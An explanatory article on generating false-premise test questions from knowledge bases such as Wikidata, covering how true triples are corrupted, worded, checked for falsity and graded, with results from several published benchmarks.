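# Generating false-premise test questions automatically from knowledge bases

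## What is a false-premise question, and what does a knowledge base contain?

A false-premise question assumes something untrue. For example, "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" has no correct answer because Lennon died in New York City. People ask such questions in good faith when they have misremembered or misunderstood something. Researchers put them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to see whether a model points out the mistake or goes along with it.

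Writing the questions by hand is slow, and in recent years several research groups have largely automated it. A program takes a true fact from a database, such as where Lennon died, replaces one part of it and turns the result into a question. Each test item consists of one question or request and a label that the grader uses to judge how a model handled it. A false-premise item assumes something untrue, while a sound item has only true premises and serves as a control.

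### What a question takes for granted

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted. Anyone who asks "When did Maria stop smoking?" presupposes that Maria used to smoke. This assumption comes from "stop", one of many words and constructions that linguists call presupposition triggers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) also lists "know", "before", "the" and ordinary names.

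A presupposition, unlike an assertion, survives when a sentence is turned into a question or a denial. "Maria used to smoke" asserts that she once smoked, but a speaker who asks "Did Maria use to smoke?" is not making that claim. "Maria has stopped smoking" presupposes that she once smoked, and "Has Maria stopped smoking?" and "Maria hasn't stopped smoking" still imply it. A listener can reject a false assertion with "no", but answering "Has Maria stopped smoking?" with either "yes" or "no" concedes that she once smoked. A listener who knows she never did has to object to the question itself.

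Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Won't Get Fooled Again*. "How many eyes does the sun have?" is a false-premise question because it assumes that the sun has eyes, while "Does the sun have eyes?" leaves that open. In *KG-FPQ*, the source of the Lennon example, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) present a large collection of questions, about half of which have the form "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?". They call these false-premise questions too, but by the stricter definition they are ordinary questions whose answer is no.

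Wording of this kind greatly affects models' accuracy. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tests models on queries that contain false claims at five levels of presupposition, from 0 to 4. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-OSS 20B, a downloadable OpenAI model, was accurate on 78.8% of false claims at the lowest level and 29.6% at the highest. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen 3 8B, a smaller Chinese model, fell from 80.0% to 55.2%.

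### Accepting, correcting, declining

In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) give the example of Peter, who believes that France has a king and asks Mary how old the king is. Mary can say that France has no king. If she answers "65" instead, Peter will conclude that she also believes in the king. Linguists call it accommodation when a listener adjusts to fit what the speaker presupposes. This is mostly harmless, as when somebody hears "my sister is picking me up" and accepts that the speaker has a sister. But when the premise is false, accommodation leaves the error uncorrected.

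A model asked a false-premise question can accept the premise and answer as if it were true, correct the premise, or decline to answer without saying what is wrong, as in "I'm afraid I can't help with that".

Lachenmaier and colleagues measured roughly these outcomes with 882 German questions about the positions of four political parties. The questions followed the pattern "Did the voters find out that party X is in favour of Y?", where party X in fact opposed Y. Seven annotators sorted the replies. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 41.4% of replies and rejected it in 38.1%. Mistral-7B accepted it in 64.1% and rejected it in 10.4%. The largest group of Llama-3-8B's replies, 48.1%, was "imprecise", meaning that they evaded the question, went off topic or left it unclear whether the model had accepted the premise. All three models date from 2024 and two of them are small, so the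 percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

Researchers have the most trouble scoring responses that decline to answer. Lachenmaier and colleagues counted "I don't have the knowledge to answer" as a rejection and gave it full credit. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) do much the same on a larger scale in *AbstentionBench*, which covers 20 datasets and counts both "I don't know" and an explicit correction as abstention. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, use a five-point scale that gives 5 to a clear, well-explained correction, 3 to a refusal or a vague doubt, and 1 to going along with the error. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would therefore catch every false premise by the AbstentionBench count but score only 3 on Wang and colleagues' scale.

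Lumping the responses together can also hide a mistake. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked models about additions to the video game Minecraft that were too recent for the reference pages the models could search. One question asked how much protection copper horse armor gives. Gemma 4 31B replied that its sources did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether the item existed. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and offered figures for golden armor instead. Llama 3.3 70B, working without the reference pages, made up a number. Copper horse armor does exist, so Qwen had rejected a true premise without evidence. Because its reply looks like a correction, a grader who checked only for pushback would have approved it. *DeclineCraft* gave credit only for replies like Gemma's.

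### Triples, types and ontologies

A knowledge base is a structured store of facts that software can search. Most of these tests draw on Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit and that supplies facts to Wikipedia and anyone else. A drug vocabulary such as RxNorm, which the US National Library of Medicine maintains, gives medicines standard names and codes so that hospitals and pharmacies can tell when their records refer to the same product.

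Wikidata stores the fact about Lennon's death as a three-part statement called a triple, (John Lennon, place of death, New York City). Lennon is the subject, New York City is the object, and "place of death" is the relation that links them. Wikidata also gives each entity and relation a code, which distinguishes those that share a name. In a Wikidata extract printed in *OmniRetrieval* (2026), for instance, Delta Air Lines is Q188920 and the relation "instance of" is P31.

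Wikidata records an entity's type with the relation "instance of". Lennon is an instance of human, and New York City is an instance of city. An ontology lists such types and relations and specifies which can go together. For example, a place of death must belong to a person and must be a place. A program can use these types to generate believable falsehoods. It can replace New York City with Liverpool, rather than the *Mona Lisa*, as Lennon's place of death without any rules specific to Lennon.

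Triples also share entities, so they form a network. For example, the fact that Lennon was born in Liverpool is a second triple with Lennon as its subject, and it puts Liverpool one step away from him in the network. Researchers usually call a knowledge base a knowledge graph when these links matter.

Hu and colleagues define a false premise in terms of triples. In their definition, a question asks for the missing part of one triple and relies on other, complete triples, which they call support triples. "How many eyes does the sun have?" asks for a quantity and relies on (sun, has property, eye). If a support triple is false, so is the premise. This makes a database of triples convenient raw material for false-premise questions. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) start from the true triple that gives Albert Einstein the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, replace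 the object with the 1920 prize, and use the resulting false triple as the premise of a question about why he won that prize. Replacing the subject or object of a true triple to make it false is called corruption.

### Test sets that people collected by hand

Researchers looked for false premises in text people had already written, or paid people to write new ones, before they turned to databases. Three collections from 2023 became standard.

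Yu, Min and colleagues (2023), in *CREPE*, wanted questions from people who were looking for an answer, so they took them from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. One user wondered how anything can ever move if every action meets an equal and opposite reaction. The two forces don't cancel out, because they act on different objects. Seeing the mistake takes some physics, and Yu and colleagues relied on the forum's commenters for that expertise. Two annotators read each question next to its most upvoted comment and judged whether the comment exposed a false presupposition. If it did, they wrote out the presupposition and a correction. They agreed on 75% of the questions, and a third annotator settled the rest. CREPE has about 8,400 labelled questions, and roughly a quarter have a false premise, including 751 of the 3,004 in the test set.

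The questions in (QA)², short for "question answering with questionable assumptions", come from real search-engine queries. One is about where in Southampton the *Titanic* was built, though the shipyard was in Belfast. Najoung Kim and colleagues, who compiled the set, included both false assumptions and ones that nobody can verify. The set has only 602 questions, and about half of them have no questionable assumptions.

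Hu and colleagues had people write the questions for FalseQA. The researchers first came up with 29 examples and sorted them into eight kinds of error, such as an event that never happened or a property that the thing does not have. Twenty annotators then wrote questions to fit these categories, prompted by words like "tennis" or "software". They also explained the error in each question and corrected it with as few changes as possible. For example, they replaced Edison with Bill Gates in a request to list some software that Edison developed. The dataset contains 2,365 pairs of original and corrected questions, 687 of them for testing.

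CREPE uses questions that people actually asked, because Yu and colleagues expected invented ones to differ a lot from these. FalseQA uses invented questions because Hu and colleagues wanted errors that any human would spot, and a premise that fooled the person asking a natural question will often fool an annotator too.

All three sets are still in use. Wang and colleagues ran models on CREPE and (QA)² in 2026, and *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports results on FalseQA's test questions after some cleaning. During the cleaning, a question about how to light and put out a fire at the same time turned up twice in FalseQA, labelled once as sound and once as false-premise.

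### Why researchers turned to generation

Natural questions are hard to label. An annotator may have to search the whole web to find out whether a premise is false, and may still get it wrong. Yu and colleagues tested this by asking two people to label 186 CREPE questions without the helpful comment. Although they could search online, their labels scored only 70.9 out of 100 against the official ones, compared with 85.1 for people who had the comment. Many of the errors came from ambiguity about what the question presupposed, which more searching would not have resolved.

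The cost keeps test sets small. A few hundred questions are enough for a rough overall score. With 300 questions, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. But a few hundred are too few to show which kinds of error a model misses. The rarest category in FalseQA makes up 4.6% of the questions, or about 32 in the test set, which raises the margin for that category to about 17 points.

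Obscure subjects are also scarce in these collections. Popular search queries are about things that many people look up, Yu and colleagues kept only Reddit posts with enough upvotes, and Hu and colleagues told their annotators to make the false premises obvious. A model could do well on these questions and still answer incorrectly about a minor film director or a village in Peru, though Wikidata has entries for both. Yuan and colleagues had two further reasons to automate. A model may have memorized questions that have been public for years, and a program can use new facts as they appear.

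Researchers who build generators hope to get many questions, labels that are known in advance, and control over difficulty. Zhu and colleagues got about 178,000 questions from 14,860 true triples by corrupting each triple in six ways and asking about each result in two formats. More recent generators can also start from other material, as in *IRB* (2026), where software alters the nodes of small knowledge graphs to plant false premises. Researchers who generate questions at this scale assume that thousands of questions made by one recipe differ enough from one another to tell them more than a few hundred varied ones would.

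The questions need no separate labelling, since whoever swaps the object knows which version of the fact was the original. This assumes that the new version is false, which is certain only when the subject has a single object for that relation, as *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) points out. For example, a person dies in one place but may have worked for five employers. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) splice parts of real terms into new ones, discard any that appear in a web-scale collection of text, and similarly assume that the rest refer to nothing.

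Zhu and colleagues use the structure of the graph to control how difficult a question is. They can replace New York City with something one step from Lennon or five, and of the same type or a different one, so the premise can range from Lennon dying in Liverpool to Lennon dying in the *Mona Lisa*. This assumes that a falsehood close to the truth in Wikidata will also be hard for a model to tell from the truth.

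## How does a stored fact become a question with a false premise?

Turning a stored fact into a test question takes eight steps, though most research groups skip or merge a few. The steps below use the fact about Lennon's death as an example.

1. Choose relations. "Place of death" works well because it is specific and nobody dies in two places.
2. Sample true triples with those relations, such as (John Lennon, place of death, New York City).
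3. Optionally, run a knowledge check. Ask the model "Where did John Lennon die?" and keep the triple only if it answers New York City.
4. Corrupt the triple by replacing its subject or its object. Here Liverpool replaces New York City.
5. Verify that the result, (John Lennon, place of death, Liverpool), is false.
6. Turn the corrupted triple into language: "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?"
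7. Pair it with a sound item. Putting the original name back gives "Where in New York City did John Lennon die?" The two questions form a minimal pair, because they differ in one name only.
8. Put both questions to the model and grade the answers. A good reply to the Liverpool question points out that Lennon died in New York City. Naming a Liverpool hospital counts as acceptance. Objecting to the New York question is the opposite mistake, over-correction.

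Three groups carried out these steps quite differently, partly because they had different goals. Yuan and colleagues were studying what goes wrong inside a model, so they needed facts that the model could demonstrably recall. Daswani, Sawant and Kim (2024) wanted questions about obscure subjects for *Syn-QA2*. Zhu and colleagues wanted a very large set with several levels of difficulty.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Daswani and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
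|---|---|---|---|
| Source of facts | Wikidata | Wikidata, plus an existing question set | A curated part of Wikidata |
| Relations | 2 | 21 | 33 for art, 57 for people, 28 for places |
| Knowledge check | Open question | None | Yes/no question |
| Part replaced | Object | Subject | Object |
| Wording | Four templates per relation | Hand-written templates | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Sound items | None beyond the knowledge check | One per false-premise item | One per six false-premise items |
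| Size | 948 to 4,004 questions per model and topic | 1,812 pairs | About 178,000 false-premise items |
| Grading | Search for the true object | Yes/no detection, with people grading a sample | Exact match for yes/no, trained judge for open answers |

### Choosing facts that the model knows

Zhu and colleagues took their triples from KoPL, a cleaned-up subset of Wikidata with 794 entity types and 363 relations, in which every entity has exactly one type. They sorted the types into art, people and places, then picked relations by hand and dropped those that seemed vague. For example, they kept "sex or gender" but dropped "family". Yuan and colleagues needed much less selection because they used only two kinds of fact: who won which prize, and when a film came out.

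Their knowledge check was stricter, however. They asked the model an open question that named the subject and the relation, and kept the triple only if the reply contained the true object. Out of fewer than a thousand prize facts, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 passed on 237 and the 13-billion version on 457. They put each surviving fact into four templates, which gave 948 questions for the smaller model and 1,828 for the larger. The film set has 1,001 facts and 4,004 questions for each model. The drawback is that every model gets its own test, so when the two versions of Llama 2 score differently on prizes, some of the difference may come from the questions.

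Zhu and colleagues instead asked a yes/no question, such as "Did John Lennon die in New York City?", three times and went on to the false-premise items if the majority answer was yes. A model that tends to say yes can pass this check without knowing the fact. Repeating the question reduces random variation but doesn't correct that bias. On art facts, the small Chinese model Baichuan2-13B passed 90.2% of the time, GPT-4 64.9% and Llama-2-13B only 19.1%. Baichuan2 probably didn't know more about art than GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Baichuan2 and Llama 2 each favour one answer regardless of the question. If so, the check accepted many facts that Baichuan2 didn't know and rejected many that Llama 2 did.

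### Replacing the object or the subject

When a generator replaces the object, the original triple still contains the right answer, so a grader knows that a good correction to the Liverpool question will mention New York City. The knowledge check also tests the relevant fact, since a model that can correctly answer where Lennon died has the information needed to reject Liverpool.

Replacing the object also makes it easy to vary the error. Zhu and colleagues corrupted each triple in six ways. Two replace the object with a neighbour of the subject in the graph, either of the same type as the original object or of a different type. Two do the same with non-neighbours. The last two also use non-neighbours, but differ in whether the new object shares the original object's relation. For example, if the triple gives the city where a person died, a city where somebody else died shares that relation.

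"Neighbour" is used loosely here to mean anything within five steps. Of the 4,994 same-type neighbours in the places set, only 237 are one step away, and 2,770 are five steps away. Things five steps apart can have little to do with each other, so many of these "near" errors may not be very near.

Daswani and colleagues replaced the subject of a triple with a similar entity. One of their triples records that the Bollywood actor Imran Khan is a relative of Aamir Khan, another actor. The program replaced Imran Khan with Ranbir Kapoor and produced the question "What is the familial connection between Ranbir Kapoor and Aamir Khan?" It measured similarity by counting overlaps across eight Wikidata properties, including sex, occupation, birthplace, schooling and party membership, and skipped the triple if no candidate had at least three overlaps. The eight properties mainly describe people, so the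 method would need a different list for rivers or chemical compounds.

A subject swap might replace Lennon with George Harrison, who had the same occupation, sex and birthplace. The resulting question, "Where in New York City did George Harrison die?", has a believable premise, but it is false because Harrison died in Los Angeles. The triple about Lennon contains no information about Harrison's death, so the researchers need a second fact to grade a correction. A model that passed a knowledge check on Lennon might also fail one on Harrison.

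When a subject swap creates a false family tie between two actors, there is no true object for the model to supply, and researchers have to establish that the two are unrelated. Daswani and colleagues point out that people seldom write such absences down. They checked the candidates by hand and kept 1,165 of 1,953, discarding those whose new premise wasn't false. But subject swaps suit relations that have no single right answer. A person can have many relatives, and a university has many graduates, so it makes more sense to change the person than to look for a wrong relative.

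### Errors that take two facts to spot

Daswani and colleagues also built "multi-hop" questions, which require a model to combine several facts. They started from HotpotQA, an existing set of such questions based on Wikipedia. Each question comes with the articles that support the answer and with distractors, which are similar articles that don't help. When a question contained the title of a supporting article, the program replaced that title with the title of the distractor that shared the most Wikipedia categories with the article.

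Roger O. Egeberg and Steven K. Galson, for instance, share the category "American public health doctors". The program also counted their shared category "Articles with ISNI identifiers", which describes the articles rather than the men. Of 893 pairs made this way, 647 remained after a manual check for nonsense and for premises that weren't false.

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) argue in *MultiHoax* that these swaps often leave it unclear whether the new premise is false or merely impossible to verify, and that the questions can sound unnatural. For their own dataset, they had one model find Wikipedia pages about seven countries and ten subject areas, and another extract facts from the pages and write questions with false premises. One question asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the 125 kg freestyle class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried Iran's flag. A model has to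 identify these as the 2016 Games in Rio and then recognize that no Iranian won that class.

An expert traced each question back to its source facts, rewrote some questions, and chose ten for every combination of country and subject, for a total of 700. This review answers the first criticism reasonably well but brings back much of the labour that generators were meant to save.

### Templates and model-written questions

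A template is a fixed sentence with slots for names. Yuan and colleagues wrote four for each of their two topics, prizes and films. The four prize templates are slightly different wordings of the question of why somebody won the false prize. Of the film templates, one is about why the film came out in the false year, two are about the film's subject, and one is about who the main characters are.

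Templates make the questions uniform, which makes their premises easy to recover. When Wang and colleagues reused the single-fact questions from Syn-(QA)² in 2026, they needed each premise as a statement, which the dataset didn't include. They could reconstruct all of them by converting each question template into a statement template and filling it from the triple. If the questions had been free-form, someone would have had to interpret each one individually.

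The danger is that a score may describe the template more than the model. On the same 1,001 films, Llama-2-13B's accuracy was 52.1% when the question was why the film came out in the false year, and 0.8% when it was who the main characters were. Two of the templates even request the same information. With *Titanic*, a 1997 film, and the false year 1995, they would give:

- "What was the film Titanic released in 1995 describing about?"
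- "What was the 1995 film Titanic about?"

Llama-2-13B scored 42.1% with the first pattern and 2.3% with the second. The smaller Llama 2 scored almost the same with both (41.5% and 41.7%), so the effect of the wording depends on the model. A researcher who had written only one pattern could have reported nearly any figure between 1% and 52% for the larger model.

The question's subject is probably part of the explanation. If a question asks why a film came out in 1995 and that year is wrong, a model that thinks about the question will notice the error, because the question is about the date. The date is incidental when the question is about the film's characters. A model that lists the right characters and ignores the wrong year has accepted the false premise, but most users would still have got the answer they wanted.

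Zhu and colleagues used language models instead of fixed templates to write the questions, with GPT-3.5 writing the yes/no questions and GPT-4 the open ones. They gave the models only the true triple and three hand-written examples for each subject area. The models wrote a sound question, which in the open format had to name both the subject and the object. A program then replaced the original object with each of the six false ones. Each false-premise question therefore forms a minimal pair with the sound question it came from, differing only in the object.

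A trial run on 1,000 triples turned up several problems:

- The triple (Daredevil, present in, Daredevil) has the same name in both places. The program replaced both and produced "Is Czechoslovakia present in the work Czechoslovakia?"
- Some relations came out as gibberish, such as "When is John Lennon languages spoken English?"
- GPT-4 sometimes chose the wrong question word.

In response, the researchers excluded triples whose object repeats all or part of the subject, dropped the troublesome relations, and had co-authors read and correct the open questions. Even so, one of the questions they print is about the reason for Walt Disney's citizenship "in the Nepal", where the stray "the" must be left over from "the United States of America". GPT-4 wrote the sentence to fit the true name, so a false name of a different kind can fit badly. For example, "Where in New York City did John Lennon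 die?" still makes sense if New York City is replaced with Liverpool, but not if it is replaced with the *Mona Lisa*.

Having a model write the questions also lets researchers vary how firmly the user holds the false belief. For *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, researchers took about 1,900 health claims from an older dataset that already had graded queries. For the other 11,000 or so claims, a model rephrased each one and wrote a query for each of the five levels. The first level is a neutral question, the second expresses a tentative belief, and the third treats the claim as established and asks about the evidence. The fourth requests an article supporting the claim, and the fifth demands one with citations. For Lennon, the fourth would be something like "Write an article about John Lennon's death in Liverpool." Such requests resemble what people ask chatbots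 to do, and they would be awkward to produce from a handful of templates when the claims range over science and general knowledge.

### Yes/no and open questions

A yes/no question such as "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?" is easy to grade, because a program only has to look for one word, and it tests the fact in isolation. But it doesn't presuppose anything false. It measures whether a model can recognize an error when asked about it directly, and models that can do this often miss the same error when it is a premise of the question.

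Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen1.5-14B, a Chinese model, correctly answered "no" to 80.6% of the yes-or-no art questions in which the false object was a same-type neighbour, but its accuracy was only 38.9% when the same false facts appeared as premises of open questions. *PhantomBench* found a similar gap with made-up concepts. Six small models wrongly treated a concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant.

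Daswani and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. GPT-4 did worse on their yes/no task than on open questions. On single-fact items, it scored 60% on the yes/no task, while two of the researchers judged 89% of its open answers acceptable in a sample of 100. The results differ because their yes/no task is different: it presents the whole question and asks whether it contains a false assumption. The researchers suggest that models struggle with a question inside a question. One older model, Flan-T5-XXL, always said "no", even when asked whether a question was a question.

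Llama-2-70B classified nearly every question as containing a false assumption, whether or not it did. It would have scored very well on the false-premise questions alone, but on balanced pairs of sound and false-premise questions it scored 50%, the same as guessing.

Open questions are closer to what users type, and they show how a model corrects the error as well as whether it does. But a person or a program has to read the replies.

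### Grading the answers

Yuan and colleagues graded open answers by string matching, counting a reply as correct if it contained the true object. This method takes the least compute, needs no second model, and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it can reject good replies and accept bad ones. For example, a program that searched replies about Lennon for "New York City" would fail "Lennon didn't die in Liverpool", which is a valid objection, and pass "He died in a Liverpool hospital after moving back from New York City", which accepts the false premise.

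Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B as a judge model, which grades the answers of the model under test. The training data was about 28,000 questions with answers, each labelled as factual or not. GPT-3.5 wrote about 13,000 of the answers, and half of its task was to write convincing false ones. The other 15,000 or so were real replies from the models under test, labelled by people. The judge agreed with the labels on 99.3% of 3,000 new GPT-3.5 answers and on 93% of 6,300 real replies with human labels.

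The second figure is the one that matters, since real replies are what the judge has to grade. Suppose that it errs equally often in both directions. If a model truly handles a share *p* of the items correctly, its measured score will be

0.93*p* + 0.07(1 − *p*) = 0.07 + 0.86*p*.

A model whose true score is 90% would get about 84%, and a ten-point gap between two models would shrink to 8.6 points. These errors are tolerable when ranking models whose scores are far apart. If the errors go more in one direction, or are more common with one model's style of reply, small differences become hard to trust. Zhu and colleagues trained the judge only for their own questions and deliberately put as many of them as possible into its training data, so other researchers can't assume it will work on a new set.

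More recent studies mostly give a general-purpose model written instructions instead, which avoids the training and allows finer categories. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash apply their five-point scale to false-premise items. They also wrote a scale for items with true premises, on which the tested model scores 5 if it doesn't try to correct anything and 1 if it wrongly "corrects" a true premise. This second scale penalizes a model that objects to everything.

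Researchers usually validate such judges on a small sample. For *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, three people labelled 400 replies as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or neutral. Measured against their majority vote, the judge had an F1 score of 0.93, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms. *PhantomBench* used 120 replies and four annotators, and the judge agreed with the annotators at least as well as each annotator agreed with the others.

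Models used as judges also tend to rate replies from their own family too highly. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, avoided this by testing models from OpenAI and Meta and using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade them. Claude matched the human graders on 49 of 50 replies, but with so few replies the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100%, and all 50 came from a single model, GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, used Gemini 3 Flash both as the judge and as one of the models under test.

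### Equivalent names and things that don't exist

Chen and colleagues made false-premise items without corrupting a triple, by using pairs of names for the same thing. Their source lists 550 common drugs, each with one brand name and one generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. They chose 50 drugs, from very common to fairly rare in models' training text, and asked models to write a letter warning that one name had new side effects and that people should take the other instead. The request falsely presupposes that the two names refer to different drugs.

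The generator doesn't have to choose a false object here, and facts missing from the database are not a concern, because the list that supplies the names also establishes that they are equivalent. The method works wherever things have two names, and Chen and colleagues also tried it on performers, writers with pseudonyms, and places. Its weakness is that it produces only one kind of error.

Chen and colleagues also graded responses more finely than most. They used four grades, based on whether the model complied with the request and whether it explained what was wrong. A model that writes the misleading letter but adds that the two drugs are identical therefore gets a different grade from one that only writes the letter.

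Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, instead ask about things that don't exist. They mix words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and check that the new names aren't in the databases the real ones came from. In one prompt, they ask for more information about the animal *Penapis lusitanica*. They make 2,000 such items for each group, and can make a fresh batch for every test so that models can't memorize them. Any information about a non-existent animal is wrong, so the answers are simple to judge. The judge model agreed with people 94.8% of the time.

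Bang and colleagues also used language models to invent businesses, events and products. They found that a model often recognizes its own inventions, so they had two models propose names and a third combine them. They then searched the web to make sure nothing real had the same name.

*PhantomBench* applies the recombination idea to many more kinds of thing, including events from Wikidata. The program uses common word sequences as frames and fills them with rarer ones, so "Battle for" and "Wagner" become "Battle for Wagner". To check that a name is new, it searches 2.3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of text for the name in four capitalizations. Two fluent English speakers found the invented names of events, works and places about as plausible as rare real ones, but less specific. This makes the label a little less reliable, because a loose name like "Dock Hill miners' strike",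 one of the set's examples, could easily fit a real strike that nobody happened to describe in those words.

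## How can the generator be sure that the premise is false?

Replacing a name in a true triple doesn't always make it false. Daswani and colleagues removed 40% of their single-fact candidates for this reason after checking them manually. If a generator skips this check, some of its false-premise items will have true premises, and a model that answers them correctly will lose marks.

### Missing facts

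A program can easily check whether a corrupted triple is in Wikidata. If it is, the program can discard it and try another name. If it isn't, the triple may be false, or it may be a fact that nobody has entered yet.

Under the closed-world assumption, any statement missing from a knowledge base is false, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of Leonard Nimoy, who played Spock in *Star Trek*. If a knowledge graph has no link between Nimoy and *Star Wars*, the closed-world assumption implies that he wasn't in the film, while the open-world assumption leaves open whether he was.

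The closed-world assumption is reasonable for a company's list of employees, but general knowledge bases have too many gaps for it. In Freebase, a large predecessor of Wikidata, 71% of the people had no place of birth listed, according to Nickel and colleagues. Gaps arise because sources are incomplete, extraction software misses facts, and volunteers have limited time. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) give no real example of an incomplete entry in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, because whenever they named one in earlier papers, readers filled the gap.

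Some generators use the closed-world assumption anyway. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) asks models to judge statements in eight languages as true or false. Its program takes triples from a Wikidata dump with data up to 11 September 2024, replaces the subject or object, and searches Wikidata for the new triple. If the triple is there, the program draws another name. Otherwise, it labels the statement "false" without expert review.

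If a generated statement happens to be true, this removes it only when Wikidata contains that fact. The risk of missing true statements may be fairly small here, because Park and colleagues kept only triples whose parts all have names in all eight languages. That favours well-known subjects, and Razniewski and colleagues report that the entries of popular subjects are usually complete. But without a manual check, there is no way to tell how many of the "false" statements are true.

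### How a corrupted triple can be true

A supposedly false premise can turn out to be true, probably most often because many relations have several correct objects. In an example by Razniewski and colleagues, a knowledge base lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland but leaves out Russia and France. A program that replaced Poland with France could produce "In what year did Marie Curie become a French citizen?" and label it a false-premise item, although she did become one. The same error can occur with schools, employers, awards, relatives and languages.

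Places are a problem even when there is only one right answer, because one place can contain another. Lennon died in Manhattan, which is part of New York City. If the generator replaces New York City with Manhattan, it produces "Where in Manhattan did John Lennon die?", and the premise is still true.

A person can also have more than one correct name. The data for *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* lists the given name of the American writer Dorothy Canfield Fisher as Dorothea. A swap to "Dorothy" would count as false, even though that is the name on her books.

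Finally, a false statement can become true. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a question set from 2023 that gives China as the official answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?" The answer is now India. A generator using old data might well have chosen India as a believable wrong answer, and the item would now penalize models with up-to-date information.

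Jiang and colleagues measured how common outdated answers are in five popular question sets. They picked out the questions whose answers can change and looked up the current answers online. Among these questions, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers in each set were out of date by July 2025. GPT-4o-mini lost marks for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of these questions, more than most of the older or smaller models. The percentages are rough because the automated lookup made mistakes. A generator can avoid most of the problem by asking about facts that don't change, such as places of death, or by putting a date in the question.

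### Believable swaps are riskier

A completely random swap nearly always makes the premise false. By Nickel and colleagues' count, Freebase had 637 million facts out of more than 10¹⁹ possible triples. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020), a comparison of methods for predicting missing links in knowledge graphs, makes the same point about random swaps. But random swaps also produce absurd premises, such as Lennon dying in the *Mona Lisa*. A generator has to choose from a much smaller pool of names to get believable premises, and that pool is likely to include the other true answers.

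Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that a subject has *n* true objects for a relation, that the knowledge base contains *k* of them, and that the program picks at random from a pool of *M* names that includes all *n*. It skips the *k* objects it knows about. The chance that its pick is accidentally true is then

(*n* − *k*) / (*M* − *k*).

For Curie's citizenship, *n* is 3 and *k* is 1. If the pool contains 200 countries, the chance is 2/199, or about 1%. If it contains only ten countries with some connection to her life, the chance is 2/9, or 22%.

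*HaSa* (2023) found the same pattern in experiments on knowledge graphs. It hid 30% of the triples in two standard graphs and generated supposedly false triples from the rest. Favouring replacements that a model could not easily distinguish from the original produced far more triples that were accidentally true than choosing replacements at random.

*NegatER* (2020) reports human judgments of 1,350 supposedly false statements about everyday matters, such as what an object is used for, with 150 statements from each of nine methods. The judges rated 75% of the randomly corrupted statements "never true", but only 41% of those from COMET, the method whose statements fitted together best in theme. A Wikidata generator would probably do better, because everyday statements are vaguer than Wikidata facts and often "sometimes true".

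The same effect may explain part of the 40% that Daswani and colleagues discarded. Their program chose replacements partly by where people had studied. When the question is also about where someone studied, a closely matched replacement is likely to have gone to the same university, which makes the new premise true. The 40% is therefore specific to their method, and a generator that swaps places of death should have to discard much less.

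### Relations with one answer

The simplest remedy is to use only relations that allow one object per subject, such as place of death. According to *CAKE* (2022), every replacement for that object is then definitely false. The generator must replace the object rather than the subject. Many people have died in New York, so replacing Lennon in "Lennon died in New York" could easily give another true triple. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* describes a sampling method that chooses which end of the triple to replace according to the type of relation.

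It is hard to find enough such relations. To get about a million true and false statements, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* selected 37 "near one-to-one" relations from Wikidata. Some, such as birthplace and father, fit that description well. But the 37 also include citizenship, languages spoken, political party, record label and spouse, which have more than one correct answer for many people.

The paper's worked example takes the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and replaces the Army with the Marine Corps to make a statement that is meant to be false. Darnell may never have been a Marine, but a person can serve in both, so his Army record doesn't prove that the new statement is false.

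In a randomly drawn sample from the same dataset, the statement labeled "true" is outdated. It is "Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson is married to Russell Edward Brand", but Hudson (the singer Katy Perry) and Brand divorced in 2012. The intended false version, in which she is married to the actress Mitzi Green, is also false, so neither statement in the pair is true. Using "was married to" would have fixed the true statement, but then a version meant to be false could accidentally be true if it named a previous or later spouse.

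### Finding out where the records are complete

A generator can use a relation with several answers if it knows that the list of answers for a particular subject is complete. If Wikidata lists all of Curie's citizenships, a question that assumes she was a citizen of any other country has a false premise.

A common shortcut is to assume that if a knowledge base has at least one object for a subject and relation, it has all of them. This partial completeness assumption often holds, but it fails for Curie in the example above, where the list includes Poland but not France.

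A count of how many items a list should contain is a more reliable guide, when one exists. Razniewski and colleagues imagine a source that gives Curie's total number of awards as 37. A knowledge base with only two of them has about 5% of the list, so a generator should not use her awards in false-premise questions. If the knowledge base has all 37, the generator can safely replace a real award with any award not on the list.

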